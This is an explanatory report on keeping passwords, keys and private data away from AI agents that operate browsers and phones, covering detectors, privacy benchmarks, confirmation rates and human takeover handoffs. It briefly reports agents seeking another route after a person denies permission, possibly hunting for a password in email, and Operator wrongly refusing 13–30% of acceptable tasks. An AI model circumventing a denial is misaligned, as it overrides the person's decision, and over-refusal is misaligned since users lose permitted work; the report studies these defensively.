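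For keys without a known prefix, a program can measure how evenly a string uses its characters. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up by character i, and the result is in bits per character. A string that repeats one character scores 0, and a string of sixteen different characters scores log₂ 16, or 4, the highest possible at that length. The three invented strings below all have sixteen characters, counting spaces and hyphens.

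| String | What it stands for | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| `your latest bill` | Ordinary words | 3.45 |
| `EL-7204-81935-KQ` | An order number | 3.70 |
| `k7Qz9mXw2RtB4vHn` | A key | 4.00 |

In the order number, thirteen characters appear once and the hyphen appears three times. The thirteen characters contribute 13 × 1/16 × 4 = 3.25 bits and the hyphens about 0.45. A threshold low enough to catch keys with a few repeated characters would catch the order number too. Longer strings are easier to tell apart, because a random mix of letters and digits can approach 6 bits per character, while English text levels off at a little over 4.

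File hashes remain a problem at any length. A hash is a fingerprint that software computes from a file, and download pages often print it so people can check their copy. A common type, SHA-256, has 64 characters drawn from sixteen symbols, the digits and the letters a to f. It therefore cannot score above 4 and typically scores about 3.8. Some API keys use the same sixteen symbols, and nobody can tell them from a hash by their characters alone. Raising the threshold above 4 excludes the hashes but also misses all those keys.

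Entropy also measures only how often each character occurs, so `0123456789abcdef` gets the maximum score of 4 despite being easy to guess. It doesn't help detect passwords that people choose themselves, which tend to look like words. A six-digit one-time code could also be a date or a meter reading. Nearby words, such as "secret key" or "order number", are often a better guide to what a string is than the string itself.

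### The same address on two pages

Names and street addresses have no checksum for a detector to verify, and whether they are sensitive depends on where they appear. A plumber puts her name, phone number and address on her website so that customers can find her, but on a clinic's appointment list the same details reveal that she is a patient. A detector that flags every address will stop the agent on most shopping and delivery pages, while one that ignores addresses will miss the clinic's list.

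*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental privacy layer for phone agents. In one example, an agent is asked to send a beach photo to Bob. It needs to find Bob and the photo, but along the way it may also see recent contacts, message previews and other people's pictures. The software therefore has to decide both whether a picture is private and whether the task requires it.

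The software from Shen and colleagues looks up the app's technical name and the name of the current screen, then assigns a default. Images in a photo gallery count as private, for example, while a settings page counts as public. It then reads the text in the screenshot, locates icons and pictures, and compares them with a short list of what the task requires. If the task requires a photo for Bob, a similar photo next to it stays private. The software treats any screen it doesn't recognise as public, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge is not the cautious choice. It could easily fail to recognise a small electricity supplier's app and treat its first page as public, even with the customer's address and bank digits on it.

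Zhang and colleagues use a language model on the user's own device to examine web pages and judge how sensitive each item is. The agent pauses at highly sensitive items until the user allows or denies access. For less sensitive ones, it keeps working while a side panel offers the user a choice. This should reduce needless interruptions, but the model still has to classify each item's sensitivity correctly.

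Software needs this kind of judgement to spot a medical detail in an ordinary email. Suppose the customer's agent searches her inbox for the electricity bill, and the message above it begins "Can we swap Thursday? My chemo starts at ten." No form field or unusual string marks the message as private. A word list might include "chemo", but it would also flag a newsletter about a cancer charity, and it would miss "they found something on the scan". A model can recognise that the sentence is about a colleague's health and has nothing to do with the bill. The site is also a useful signal, since any inbox is likely to contain other people's private information.

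### Logins in stages, QR codes and keys on screen

Many logins take up several pages. The customer enters an email address or customer number on the first, the password on the second and a one-time code on the third. A program that looks for password fields finds nothing on the first page, which usually does little harm. But if it resumes taking screenshots as soon as the password field disappears, it may capture the code as the customer types it into a plain text field. Some sites split the code into six boxes, so a text search for a six-digit number won't find it. It is safer to treat the login as one event and keep capture off until the customer hands back control.

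A check that works on text cannot read a QR code. When someone sets up an authenticator app, the QR code on the screen usually contains the secret from which the app will generate all future one-time codes. A screenshot of it is more useful to a thief than any single one-time code, because the secret does not expire after half a minute. Many other QR codes contain no secret, such as one that links to a restaurant's menu. To tell them apart, a program can decode the image on the device and check whether the contents start with `otpauth`, as those for authenticator apps generally do. If the program has no decoder, it can at least withhold any QR code on a security settings page.

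Terminals, the text windows in which developers type commands, have no form fields either. A command can print a configuration file with several keys in it, and a long key may run over two lines, so a search for the full pattern fails. The name before the key is often the best clue, as in a line that begins `API_KEY=`. Developer dashboards tend to show a key in plain text once, when the user creates it, and then cover it with dots. Some have a button that copies the key without displaying it.

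Such a button helps only if the agent uses it, but Operator nearly always retyped keys from the image, even when it could have sent a command's output straight to a file. OpenAI saw it do the same with Bitcoin wallet addresses and found that it had particular trouble with random-looking strings. In a separate test, OpenAI asked it to find a published Ebola virus genome and report the first 60 letters of the sequence. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but misread or miscounted the letters each time.

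If an agent misreads a key, its task fails, but the error does little to protect the secret. If one character is wrong in a 40-character key, each drawn from 62 letters and digits, someone who obtains the faulty copy has only 40 × 61, or 2,440, corrections to try. The error may also get the key past a filter that searches the agent's output for exact copies of known keys. OpenAI ran these tests in January 2025. Newer models probably read such strings more accurately, but the keys would still be exposed.

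### Judging a screen before sending it

Judging context takes a capable model, and the most capable one available is usually the agent's own. But that model can only judge a screenshot after receiving it, along with any key or colleague's diagnosis it shows. Shen and colleagues therefore reject designs that use the remote model to decide what to protect. They apply the same reasoning to the user's request, which can also be private. For example, a customer who types "find the letter about my biopsy" has disclosed the biopsy before the agent opens a page.

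The program therefore has to make the decision with whatever it can check beforehand.

| Signal | What the program reads | Earliest point at which it can check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site or app | The web address or the app's name | Before taking a screenshot | Small companies that are on no list |
| Field type, label or accessibility role | Page code or the list of elements | Before taking a screenshot | Displayed keys, custom-drawn fields |
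| Capture-blocking flag | Nothing, since the system returns a blank image | During the screenshot | Apps that never set the flag |
| Key prefix, Luhn checksum or entropy | Page text, or text read from the image | Before the screenshot if page text is available, otherwise before sending it | Chosen passwords, ordinary prose |
| Small model on the device | Page text or the image | Before sending the screenshot | Subtle context, unfamiliar screens |
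| The agent's own remote model | The screenshot | After sending it | Nothing can be withheld by then |

A program can capture the screen, keep the image in the device's memory and run the checks before sending anything. If a check finds sensitive data, the program can delete the image. On a web page, it should check the page again after the capture, because a key can appear between the first check and the screenshot. The checks also have to cover everything the agent sends. Holding back a screenshot of an API key does little good if the page's code, which contains the key, goes to the model in the same step.

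For the electricity bill, a simple check would be enough at the login page, where the password field would stop the agent before it took a screenshot. The account overview has no password field, shows too few bank digits for a checksum, and contains an address that looks like any other. There, the program has to rely on a small local model or on a rule that the customer set for this site. If neither applies, the safer default is to hold the screenshot and ask her.

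In a cloud browser, these checks run on the provider's computer, not the customer's. They can still keep a screenshot out of the model's input, but the page with her address and bank digits has already loaded on a machine the provider controls.

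## How often agents miss sensitive moments

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents ask the user to confirm before they do something risky. It reports recall, which is the share of moments needing a safeguard when the agent used one, so an agent with 92% recall misses 8 of every 100 such moments. These figures are only indirect evidence about passwords, because they don't measure how often an agent gives the user control at a login page.

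### OpenAI's tests of confirmations

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and found an average recall of 92%. It reported that the risk from the model's mistakes fell by roughly 90%, mostly because of confirmations. The average could hide weak categories, since it would also be 92% if recall were 100% in sixteen categories and 60% in the other four, where the agent would miss 40% of cases.

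In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and ran the test again. OpenAI (2025) reported a score of 94%, with a confirmation before every financial transaction in the test. With about 600 tasks, chance alone can move such a score by roughly two points either way, so the real difference between the two models may be smaller than the difference in their scores.

ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% two months later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI called this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were counted wrongly. The same table lists the two earlier versions of Operator at 90.8% and 92.1%, lower than the 92% and 94% OpenAI first reported, so the test or its scoring probably changed. The three models can still reasonably be compared within the July table, where ChatGPT agent did no better than the o3 version of Operator.

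Most of the misses seem to have involved less serious actions. ChatGPT agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions (on a shared document, for example) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Users would want this pattern, though OpenAI doesn't state how many cases each percentage is based on.

OpenAI also manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, and it passed all eight. This is a small sample, since an agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass eight in a row about once in 17 attempts. For the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI had reviewed nine similar scenarios and described the remaining risk as low, without giving a score.

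A confirmation hides nothing from the model, so an agent could score 100% in these tests and still read every password. But an agent could also be better at requesting takeovers than confirmations, because a login page is easier to recognise than, say, a calendar deletion that affects other people. The 91% to 94% figures don't show whether agents are better or worse at requesting takeovers.

### Phone agents that notice but don't warn

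Academic benchmarks come closer to testing whether a model notices private content. *Mind the Third Eye! Benchmarking Privacy Awareness in MLLM-powered Smartphone Agents* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAPA-Bench, a set of 7,138 scenarios from 50 English-language phone apps. Each scenario pairs a screenshot with an instruction, such as a request to log in that includes the password. The researchers scored whether a model flagged the scenario as private and, separately, whether it gave the user a sensible warning before acting. They ran the warning test with no hint about privacy, with an implicit hint and with an explicit one.

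| Model | Flagged as private, all scenarios | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity | Warned, no hint | Warned, explicit hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-UI | 34% | 32% | 36% | 16% | 19% |
| SpiritSight Agent | 33% | 34% | 31% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28% | 17% | 38% | 12% | 40% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 36% | 24% | 46% | 15% | 52% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 80% | 78% | 80% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 56% | 91% | 19% | 67% |
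| GPT-4o | 80% | 68% | 89% | 16% | 55% |

GPT-4o flagged four in five scenarios as sensitive, but without a hint it warned the user in fewer than one in six. For most models, a lack of instructions partly explained the missing warnings, since an explicit hint more than tripled the warning rate for both GPT-4o and Gemini. The explicit hint did little for Show-UI, a small model built for operating phones, which warned slightly less often with it than with an implicit hint.

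Most models also did better on more sensitive content. The high level includes account credentials, ID numbers and precise locations, while the low level includes content such as browsing history and shopping cart items. Gemini missed 44% of the low-sensitivity scenarios but only 9% of the high-sensitivity ones. This is mildly encouraging for passwords, but 9% is still a high miss rate for something that unlocks an account.

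Every scenario in SAPA-Bench is sensitive, so a model that answered "private" to everything would score 100%. Without harmless screens, the test can't distinguish a model that recognizes sensitive data from one that flags everything. LLaVA-NeXT may have tended to flag indiscriminately. It flagged about 80% of scenarios at every level of sensitivity but named the right category of data for only 2.6% of those it flagged.

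GPT-4o also helped build the benchmark. It selected the likely sensitive screenshots from about 80,000 and drafted the instructions and labels, which seven students then checked. Sensitive screenshots that it missed were unlikely to be included, which probably raised its own score and made the benchmark easier for every model tested.

Like OpenAI's tests, SAPA-Bench rewards models for asking the user to confirm. Its reference answer warns of a possible leak and requests confirmation before the agent proceeds, so a model can score well and then enter the PIN itself. The tested models are also old. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash have had several successors, and the open models had at most 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The percentages have probably changed a good deal since, but any newer model is worth testing for a difference between recognising private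 data and acting on it.

### Phones, desktops and kinds of data

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIGuard-Bench*, used newer models and whole errands. They recorded agents carrying out 241 tasks, 135 on Android phones and 106 on Linux desktops, which produced 4,080 screenshots. Annotators drew a box around each private item and recorded its risk level, its category and whether the agent needed it for the task. Eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then tried to find the same items. These are their average scores:

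| What the model had to get right | Android | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the screenshot contains anything private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| The text and position of each private item | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Text, position, risk level, category and need, all together | 8.8% | 0.6% |

Only the top row is directly relevant to a handoff, since a program that is going to pause doesn't need to know where on the screen the password is. But those scores may overstate how well the models detect private data. Wang and colleagues count the current time as low-risk private data, and phones usually display it at the top of the screen, so nearly every phone screenshot could qualify as private and a model that always answered yes would score well.

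The middle row matters for masking, which covers private items and lets the agent continue. Its scores are probably too harsh, because a model's box counts only if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least 60% of the total area the two cover. A box of the same size as the annotator's fails if it is more than a quarter of its width to one side. A model can therefore read a card number correctly but get no credit because its box is imprecise.

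Even allowing for that, desktops are clearly harder. Wang and colleagues attribute this to denser screens, with more text and several private items at once. In the electricity supplier's phone app, for example, the account overview might be one card with a balance and a button. On a desktop, the same page could show the customer's name in one corner, her address in another and the consumption chart between them, with her email open in the next window. Testing a detector only on phones would therefore make it look much better than it is.

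The kind of data matters as well. For Qwen3.5, a large open model, Wang and colleagues broke down the share of items it located by category:

| Category | Share of items located |
|---|---|
| Identity, such as names and usernames | 11.1% |
| Contact and financial details | 7.3% |
| Technical and device data | 7.2% |
| Behaviour and context, such as location and activity | 5.2% |
| Special categories, such as health and religion | 5.1% |
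| Inferences and profiles, such as preferences | 2.4% |

The strict rule about boxes lowers all of these numbers, so their order is more informative than their levels. Names and account details have a recognisable form, unlike a colleague's message about chemotherapy, which would belong near the bottom of this table. The benchmark's examples for its highest risk level include full names, bank card numbers and email addresses, but not passwords or API keys, so the benchmark offers little evidence about secrets.

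People don't fully agree on what is private either. When ten annotators independently labelled the same group of tasks, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Wang and colleagues then blacked out every item the annotators had marked and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to list any private content it could still find. It recovered 6.6% of the items, mainly because the annotators had left some private text unmarked. Because annotators could miss private content, the researchers did not calculate precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are right. An extra alarm might be the model's mistake or something the annotators should have marked.

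Better instructions reduced some of the models' errors. Definitions with examples of each risk level worked better than brief ones, and telling a model what the agent was trying to do helped it judge which private items the task required. Adding earlier screenshots hardly helped. A local detector could therefore be fairly light, using the current screen and a good description of the task but no long history of screenshots.

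### Planning from covered screenshots

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model can still plan when private items are hidden. Each model planned a task from the original screenshots and again from protected copies, which replaced the private items with black boxes, a mosaic, random blocks or invented text. GPT-5 compared the two plans at each step and scored them from 0 (different goals) to 4 (same action, target and intent). The researchers treat an average of 3 as acceptable.

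Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, with 2.98 on Android and 2.64 on desktops. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.78 and 2.55. Smaller models trained to operate screens did worse. GUI-Owl-7B scored 2.51 on Android but 0.85 on desktops, and Microsoft's Fara-7B averaged 1.08 across both. A general model can often guess what a black box covers from the layout around it, while a specialised one seems to depend more on seeing the kind of screen it trained on.

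An AI judge assigned the scores, but people who rated 587 of the same steps gave the identical score 67% of the time and were within one point 97% of the time. A bigger limitation is that the agents never acted on their plans. Whatever a model proposed, it next saw the screenshot from the original recording, so a bad plan had no consequences. Each model also planned only once from the original screenshots, so some of the lost points may be ordinary variation between runs.

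Two further tests suggest that covering private items disrupts the work. On 970 Android screenshots where the next step was a click, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the right target 98% of the time before black boxes covered the private items and 78% afterward. In a trial with a live agent, hiding only high-risk items reduced task success moderately, while hiding medium- and low-risk items too reduced it steeply. So a detector that flags too much can keep an agent from finishing a task even if the agent never pauses.

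### The filter in Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft's Recall is a Windows feature that keeps taking screenshots so that users can search what they did earlier. Its sensitive-information filter has to decide from what is on screen whether to keep a screenshot, much as a program that checks an agent's screenshots has to decide whether to send them. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), the filter is on by default and "helps reduce" the storage of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers.

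Avram Piltch tested a preview version of Recall for Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. The test took place by 13 December 2024, when gHacks published a summary in *The revised Recall on Windows 11 is still recording information*. The filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops, where Recall saved no picture of the card details. But Recall did save pictures of a Notepad window containing a username, a password and a card number with "Capital One Visa" beside it; a PDF loan application containing a Social Security number; and a web page Piltch had built that explicitly asked for a credit card number.

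Piltch retested Recall's filter for The Register's *Tested* (1 August 2025) and found that it still failed in many cases. The filter usually worked when a word such as "password" was on the screen, according to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*. But It's FOSS reported that Recall captured card numbers, passwords and Social Security numbers during the test.

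The same journalist ran both tests and picked cases likely to cause trouble, so the results don't give a miss rate. The filter worked on ordinary shop checkouts but missed sensitive data in places that don't look sensitive, such as a text file. Developers often keep API keys in text files, and an agent working on a desktop could easily open one. A miss would also matter more with an agent, because its program usually sends screenshots to another company, while Recall encrypts them and stores them on the user's own computer.

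### From one moment to a whole errand

A recall of 92% sounds high, but it describes a single moment, and an errand can contain several. As an illustration, suppose that an agent catches each sensitive moment with a probability of 92% and that its errors are independent, so that missing one moment makes it no more likely to miss another. The chance of catching all ten moments in a long errand is then

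0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

or about 43%. For three moments, such as the password, the code and the account overview in the electricity errand, it is 78%. To catch all ten in nine errands out of ten, the agent would need a recall of about 99% at each moment.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because whatever causes one miss is often still there at the next step. If a model fails to recognise that the supplier's "access phrase" is a password, it will probably fail again when the site rejects the first attempt and shows the form again. Suppose, at the other extreme, that an agent either catches every sensitive moment in an errand or misses them all. With the same 92% recall, it would complete 92% of errands without a miss and leak everything in the remaining 8%. The average is 0.8 misses for every ten moments in both cases, but independent errors expose most users now and then, whereas clustered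 errors leave most users unaffected and every month expose a customer whose supplier has an odd login page.

Real errors probably lie somewhere in between. A developer could find out where by reporting the share of errands with no misses alongside the recall for single moments. Clustered errors are also easier to fix. Adding one supplier's login page to a list removes all the misses that page caused, whereas scattered errors have no comparable fix.

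### Missed moments and needless pauses

An agent that stopped at every screen would catch every sensitive moment, but few people would use it. A detector therefore needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Because most screens are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. For example, if 20 of 1,000 screens are sensitive, a detector with 92% recall that raises an alarm on 5% of harmless screens would catch about 18 of the sensitive screens and raise 49 false alarms.

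| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive screens | 18.4 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Harmless screens | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All screens | 67.4 | 932.6 | 1,000 |

Of the 67.4 alarms, 18.4 are correct, a precision of about 27%. Nearly three in four pauses would therefore be unnecessary, even though the detector is correct on about 95% of all screens. If the false alarms were independent, a task with a dozen screens would have about a 45% chance of at least one unnecessary pause.

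In this example, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than raising recall. Perfect recall would lift precision only from 27% to 29%. If the detector instead raised an alarm on 1% of harmless screens, precision would reach 65%. Operator's monitor for prompt injections had a false-alarm rate of about a third of one percent, which would give a precision of 85% here. A detector for private data may not reach that rate, but a useful one would have to aim for it.

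The threshold for pausing should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer whose password leaks spends 20 minutes changing it and checking her account, while a needless pause takes 30 seconds of her time. A miss then wastes 40 times as much time as a needless pause, so the agent should pause whenever the chance that the screen shows a password is more than 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. Her street address is printed on every page of the supplier's site and dozens of companies already have it, so a miss may do almost no harm, and the agent should hardly ever pause for it. A single threshold for all "sensitive data" would either miss too many passwords or cause too many pauses for addresses.

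This arithmetic leaves out how false alarms affect later prompts. People who see many needless prompts may start approving them unread, which makes the real ones less useful. A detector that seems cautious because it prompts often may therefore protect less than one with fewer prompts.

Masking sensitive data also involves a trade-off between privacy and task completion. When Shen and colleagues ran a phone agent on 116 ordinary tasks, it completed 77 (66%) without protection and 64 (55%) with their selective masking system. In a separate test of 28 tasks, they planted private details in the apps and scored how much of this information a reader could infer from screenshots of successful runs. The score was 0.766 without protection, 0.752 when the software replaced only sensitive text, and 0.268 with the full system. Replacing only text made little difference because much of the information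 was in pictures or could be inferred from the rest of the screen.

A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once. In OpenAI's tests of refusals, the January 2025 version of Operator refused 97% of requests for illicit activities but also wrongly refused 30% of acceptable tasks. The o3 version refused 100% of the illicit requests and wrongly refused 13% of the acceptable tasks. Changing the threshold alone would have improved one figure at the expense of the other. Better models might also reduce both errors in takeovers, but confirming this would require measuring both.

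### What a test of takeover should measure

A useful test would include login pages of many designs, logins spread over several pages, password boxes with unusual names and settings pages that display a new key. It would also include many harmless pages that look similar, such as a newsletter sign-up or a box for a postcode. SAPA-Bench has no harmless screens. A test with equal numbers of sensitive and harmless pages would make precision look better than it will be in use. In the example above, a detector with the same recall and 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 95% if half the screens were sensitive.

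Scoring an agent only as "stopped" or "didn't stop" at each page is too coarse, because an agent that asks the customer to type her password into the chat has stopped, but the outcome is bad. The scoring should separate at least four results at a login page: the agent hands over the controls, asks for approval and types the password itself, asks for the password in the chat, or carries on without stopping. Only the handover keeps the password from the model, and only if the program has stopped taking screenshots.

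The timing of a handover is harder to observe from outside. A tester can plant a unique fake password or key in each scenario and then search everything the program sends to the model for that string, including images, page code and the agent's own notes. If the string turns up, the secret leaked, even if the agent asked for a takeover a moment later. This method tests the whole product, including its site lists and field checks, not just the model. For a product with a cloud browser, only the provider can search the model's input, so an outside tester would need the provider's cooperation.

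A small test cannot establish that an agent rarely misses sensitive moments. Microsoft's test of Fara-7B's critical points had 23 tasks, and OpenAI's manual test of data sharing had eight. To be 95% confident that an agent hands over at 99% or more of logins, a tester would need about 300 logins in a row without a miss. The logins would have to differ, because repeating one login page 300 times mostly measures how consistently the agent handles that page.

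Results should include the product version and the date, and be broken down by phone and desktop and by kind of secret. The most informative pair of numbers for a user is probably the share of errands in which no secret reached the model and the average number of needless pauses per errand. They should be reported together because it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse.

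## Passing control to the person and back

When an agent stops at the electricity supplier's login page, the customer has to find out that it is waiting, reach the browser, sign in and return control, while the program keeps the agent from interfering. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also rents out remote browsers, has documented this process in unusual detail. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 15 April that a person could step into a live session of its Browser Run service. It later added a structured handoff, so developers no longer had to write code that kept checking whether the person had finished.

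### From the pause to the next screenshot

The table shows a full handoff in the electricity errand. The right-hand column draws on Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, the guide for developers who use the service.

| State | At the supplier's login page | In Cloudflare's handoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | It makes no more clicks | The developer's script decides when to stop |
| Its input is locked | It can't type, click or read the page | The script waits for a completion message |
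| The person gets a notification | The customer's phone buzzes | The script sends her a link, for example by email or Slack |
| A live view opens | She sees the supplier's page | The link shows one tab of the remote browser |
| The person acts | She types her password and code | Her input goes to the remote browser |
| She signals completion | She presses a button | She selects "Done" or "Failed" |
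| The agent looks again | The program checks the page, then takes a screenshot | The script continues, with any checks the developer wrote |

The second state is the easiest to get wrong because a waiting script may still have access to the session. Cloudflare warns that when someone watches through a read-only link, other connections and scripts can still control the session. A developer should assume the same is true during a handoff. If a second script clicks the supplier's search box while the customer is typing her password, the rest of it will appear there in plain text.

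Some tools have an explicit lock. LlamaIndex, which makes software for building agents, provides a `take_control()` command for Amazon's remote browser that pauses the automation until `release_control()` hands the browser back. Amazon gives the automation and the person's live view separate connections, so a developer should be able to disconnect the agent without disconnecting the person.

The lock has to stop the agent's program from reading the page as well as clicking on it. In Cloudflare's older, manual method, the script detects a finished login by repeatedly checking the page while the person works. Cloudflare's example checks only a hidden tag where GitHub puts the username after login, but a script with that access could also read the password field.

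### Links that expire and buttons that prove little

A Cloudflare live-view link lasts five minutes unless the developer sets a longer period, up to an hour. The handoff has a separate timeout of up to 30 minutes, and if the developer leaves it out, the script waits indefinitely. In Cloudflare's sample code, the link lasts five minutes and the handoff ten. A customer who opens the link in the seventh minute would find it expired while the script was still waiting. A developer can avoid this by sending her to a page that creates a new link when she arrives.

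Cloudflare advises matching the timeout to the task, with two or three minutes for a quick step and 10 to 15 for a complex one. That works for an operator at a desk, but if a customer is at dinner while her agent works, most of the delay comes before she picks up her phone and has little to do with how hard the login is.

When the time runs out, the script receives the same kind of completion message as when the customer presses a button, but with a reason instead of a success result. The sample code prints the reason and closes the browser, so a customer who was halfway through typing her password has to start again. A better program would warn her a minute before the time runs out and offer her more.

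A "Done" message shows only that the customer pressed the button. She may have pressed it after the site rejected her code, or before the next page loaded. The GitHub tag is better evidence because it stays empty until somebody has signed in. Using both is safer, since the tag can fill in while the customer is still deciding whether to have the site remember the device.

The program should treat "Failed" as an instruction to stop and ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, observes that agents look for another route when someone denies them permission. If the customer declines to log in, the agent might search her email for an old bill, or for her password.

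The link is also sensitive. Browser Use, another remote-browser service, tells developers to treat its live-view link as a credential, because anyone who has it can operate the browser. If the link were posted in a shared Slack channel, any colleague there could get into the customer's electricity account once she had signed in.

### What gets recorded during a takeover

OpenAI and Bytebot have both let users take over from an agent, but they differ in what they record during the takeover. OpenAI stated that ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. Bytebot makes an agent that works on its own desktop. According to Bytebot's *Takeover Mode*, Bytebot logs the user's clicks, typing and key presses and takes a screenshot for every action. Bytebot warns users not to enter anything they don't want captured.

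Bytebot records the user's actions during takeover because it presents the mode partly as a way of teaching. A user demonstrates how to reach a report in the company's software, for example, and the agent then repeats the recorded steps. For logins, Bytebot recommends a separate Desktop tab, where it records nothing. But takeover mode also switches on automatically when the agent marks a task as needing help, and an agent stuck at a login page could well do that. The user would then be in the recorded mode when they need to log in. Takeover therefore doesn't guarantee privacy, and users have to find out what each product captures.

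The provider or developer may keep a recording even when the model receives nothing. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes an optional feature that stores page changes, clicks, form interactions and network requests in the developer's own storage. A person can take over and release the browser in the live view, but AWS does not promise that recording stops while they have control. A login form sends the password in a network request, so a developer should test with a fake password and search the stored files for it. Cloudflare's *Session recording* also captures mouse and keyboard events, and the developer has to choose at the start of a session whether to record it.

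Browserless' *Session Replay* shows that a service can record a session without exposing the login. While a person is connected through its interactive link, Browserless masks text inputs in the recording, including passwords and one-time codes. The developer can later see that somebody filled in the form but not what they typed.

With a cloud browser, the remote computer has to receive the password even if the model receives no screenshot and the logs contain nothing. A website's encryption protects data between the browser and the site, but the customer's keystrokes must first travel from her phone to the provider's machine, where the browser puts them into the form before encrypting the request to the supplier. The password is therefore briefly readable on a computer she doesn't control. She has to trust the provider to run that machine honestly and keep intruders out, which isn't necessary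 when she takes over a browser on her own laptop.

Promises about one product also don't automatically apply to its successor. Besides using ChatGPT Work's separate sign-in form, a user can take over the whole cloud browser through a link. OpenAI doesn't state on that browser's help page what it captures while the user is in control, and its old promise about screenshots in ChatGPT agent isn't evidence either way.

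### What the agent receives on its return

Even if the takeover itself was private, the first screenshot afterward can expose what the customer typed, because the program captures whatever she left on the page. If her first attempt failed, she may have clicked "show password" to find the typo and then pressed "Done" with the password still readable.

| What may be left | How it got there | What to do before the first screenshot |
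|---|---|---|
| A readable password | She clicked "show password" after a typo | Clear the field, or leave the page |
| A one-time code | The site rejected it, or the next page hasn't loaded | Wait for the next page, and clear the field if it doesn't come |
| Recovery codes | The site made her set up a second login step | Have her save them and close the page |
| An open inbox | She fetched an emailed code in the remote browser | Sign out of the email account and close the tab |
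| Her name and address | The supplier prints them on every account page | Mask them if the task doesn't need them, or accept that the model will receive them |

The inbox is probably the worst of these to expose, because an open email session lets the agent read her messages and request password resets for other accounts even after the code expires. She should read the code on her phone instead.

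A program can reasonably ask the customer to clear private information from the screen before pressing "Done", but it shouldn't depend on this. It is better to load a known page before capturing anything. After the login, the program can open the list of bills directly, which discards the form and its contents. Before taking a screenshot, it should check that the address is right, that no filled password field remains and that the page shows some sign of a logged-in user. If a check fails, it should return control to the customer rather than send the model a screenshot to diagnose the problem.

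Usernames need to be considered separately, since they usually appear because the login worked. Cloudflare's manual example reads the GitHub username straight after login and prints it to the program's log. This is convenient for a developer testing the code, but in a finished product it puts personal data in a log the user never sees, when the message "signed in" would be enough.

The agent may also fail to pick up where it left off. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent would try to continue from its earlier state, but might have to re-establish the run or prompt the user again if the takeover or the resumption failed. This could happen because the supplier's site dropped the half-finished session, the remote browser closed, or the login led to a page the agent didn't expect. Before the handoff, the program should save the task's progress, for instance "find last month's bill, not yet downloaded",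 so that if the return fails, the customer has to do no more than log in again. The program doesn't need to save the password for the retry.

### Codes, CAPTCHAs and passkeys

One-time codes expire, so the handoff should begin before the step that sends the code, or include a clear way to request another one. Suppose the supplier's code is valid for five minutes. If the customer types the password herself, the site sends the code while she is already at the browser, and she has enough time to enter it. If software fills in the password and the agent calls her only for the code, the five minutes start before she is notified. If she sees the notification six minutes later, the code no longer works. An authenticator app causes less trouble because it can produce a fresh code whenever she arrives.

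The browser session can expire as well. Browser Use's *Human in the loop* gives a limit of 15 minutes without activity and four hours in total. A customer who answers after 20 minutes of inactivity would find no browser to take over, even if the link or code still worked. If the person needs longer, Browser Use suggests sending the agent a trivial task such as "wait" to reset the inactivity timer. During a login, a developer should first check that this task doesn't make the agent take a screenshot.

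CAPTCHAs are a good reason to hand control to a person. AWS notes that popular sites detect automated browsing and require human verification, and it suggests a live view where users can solve the puzzle. The site may ask again after the agent resumes, because the agent is still using a remote browser. OpenAI tells users of Work's cloud browser that a website may block it even if the site works in their own browser, which a person can't fix by taking over in the live view.

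Passkeys are harder to handle than passwords because the customer has nothing to type. A passkey is a cryptographic key that normally stays on her phone or computer, or in a password manager that syncs it between her devices. The website sends a challenge, her device signs it after she unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN, and the site checks the signature. A live view typically sends her only pictures and returns only her mouse and keyboard input. The remote browser looks for the passkey on the machine where it runs, but hers isn't there.

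On an unfamiliar computer nearby, the customer could usually sign in with a passkey by scanning a QR code and approving the login on her phone. That method generally uses Bluetooth to check that the phone is close to the computer, so it wouldn't work with a server in a data centre. Some remote-desktop software can get around this by passing the request back to the user's own device. But Cloudflare's handoff guide mentions multi-factor authentication, single sign-on and CAPTCHAs, not passkeys, and OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser doesn't mention passkeys either. A developer should test passkeys with the particular service and site before relying on them. If they fail, the customer needs a password, another sign-in method or a browser on her own device.

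### Reaching someone who has walked away

The handover works only if the customer notices the request, and with a cloud browser, she may be on a train when the supplier's login page appears. She may also leave halfway. In Bytebot, a user who exits the task view without releasing control leaves the task stuck in takeover mode.

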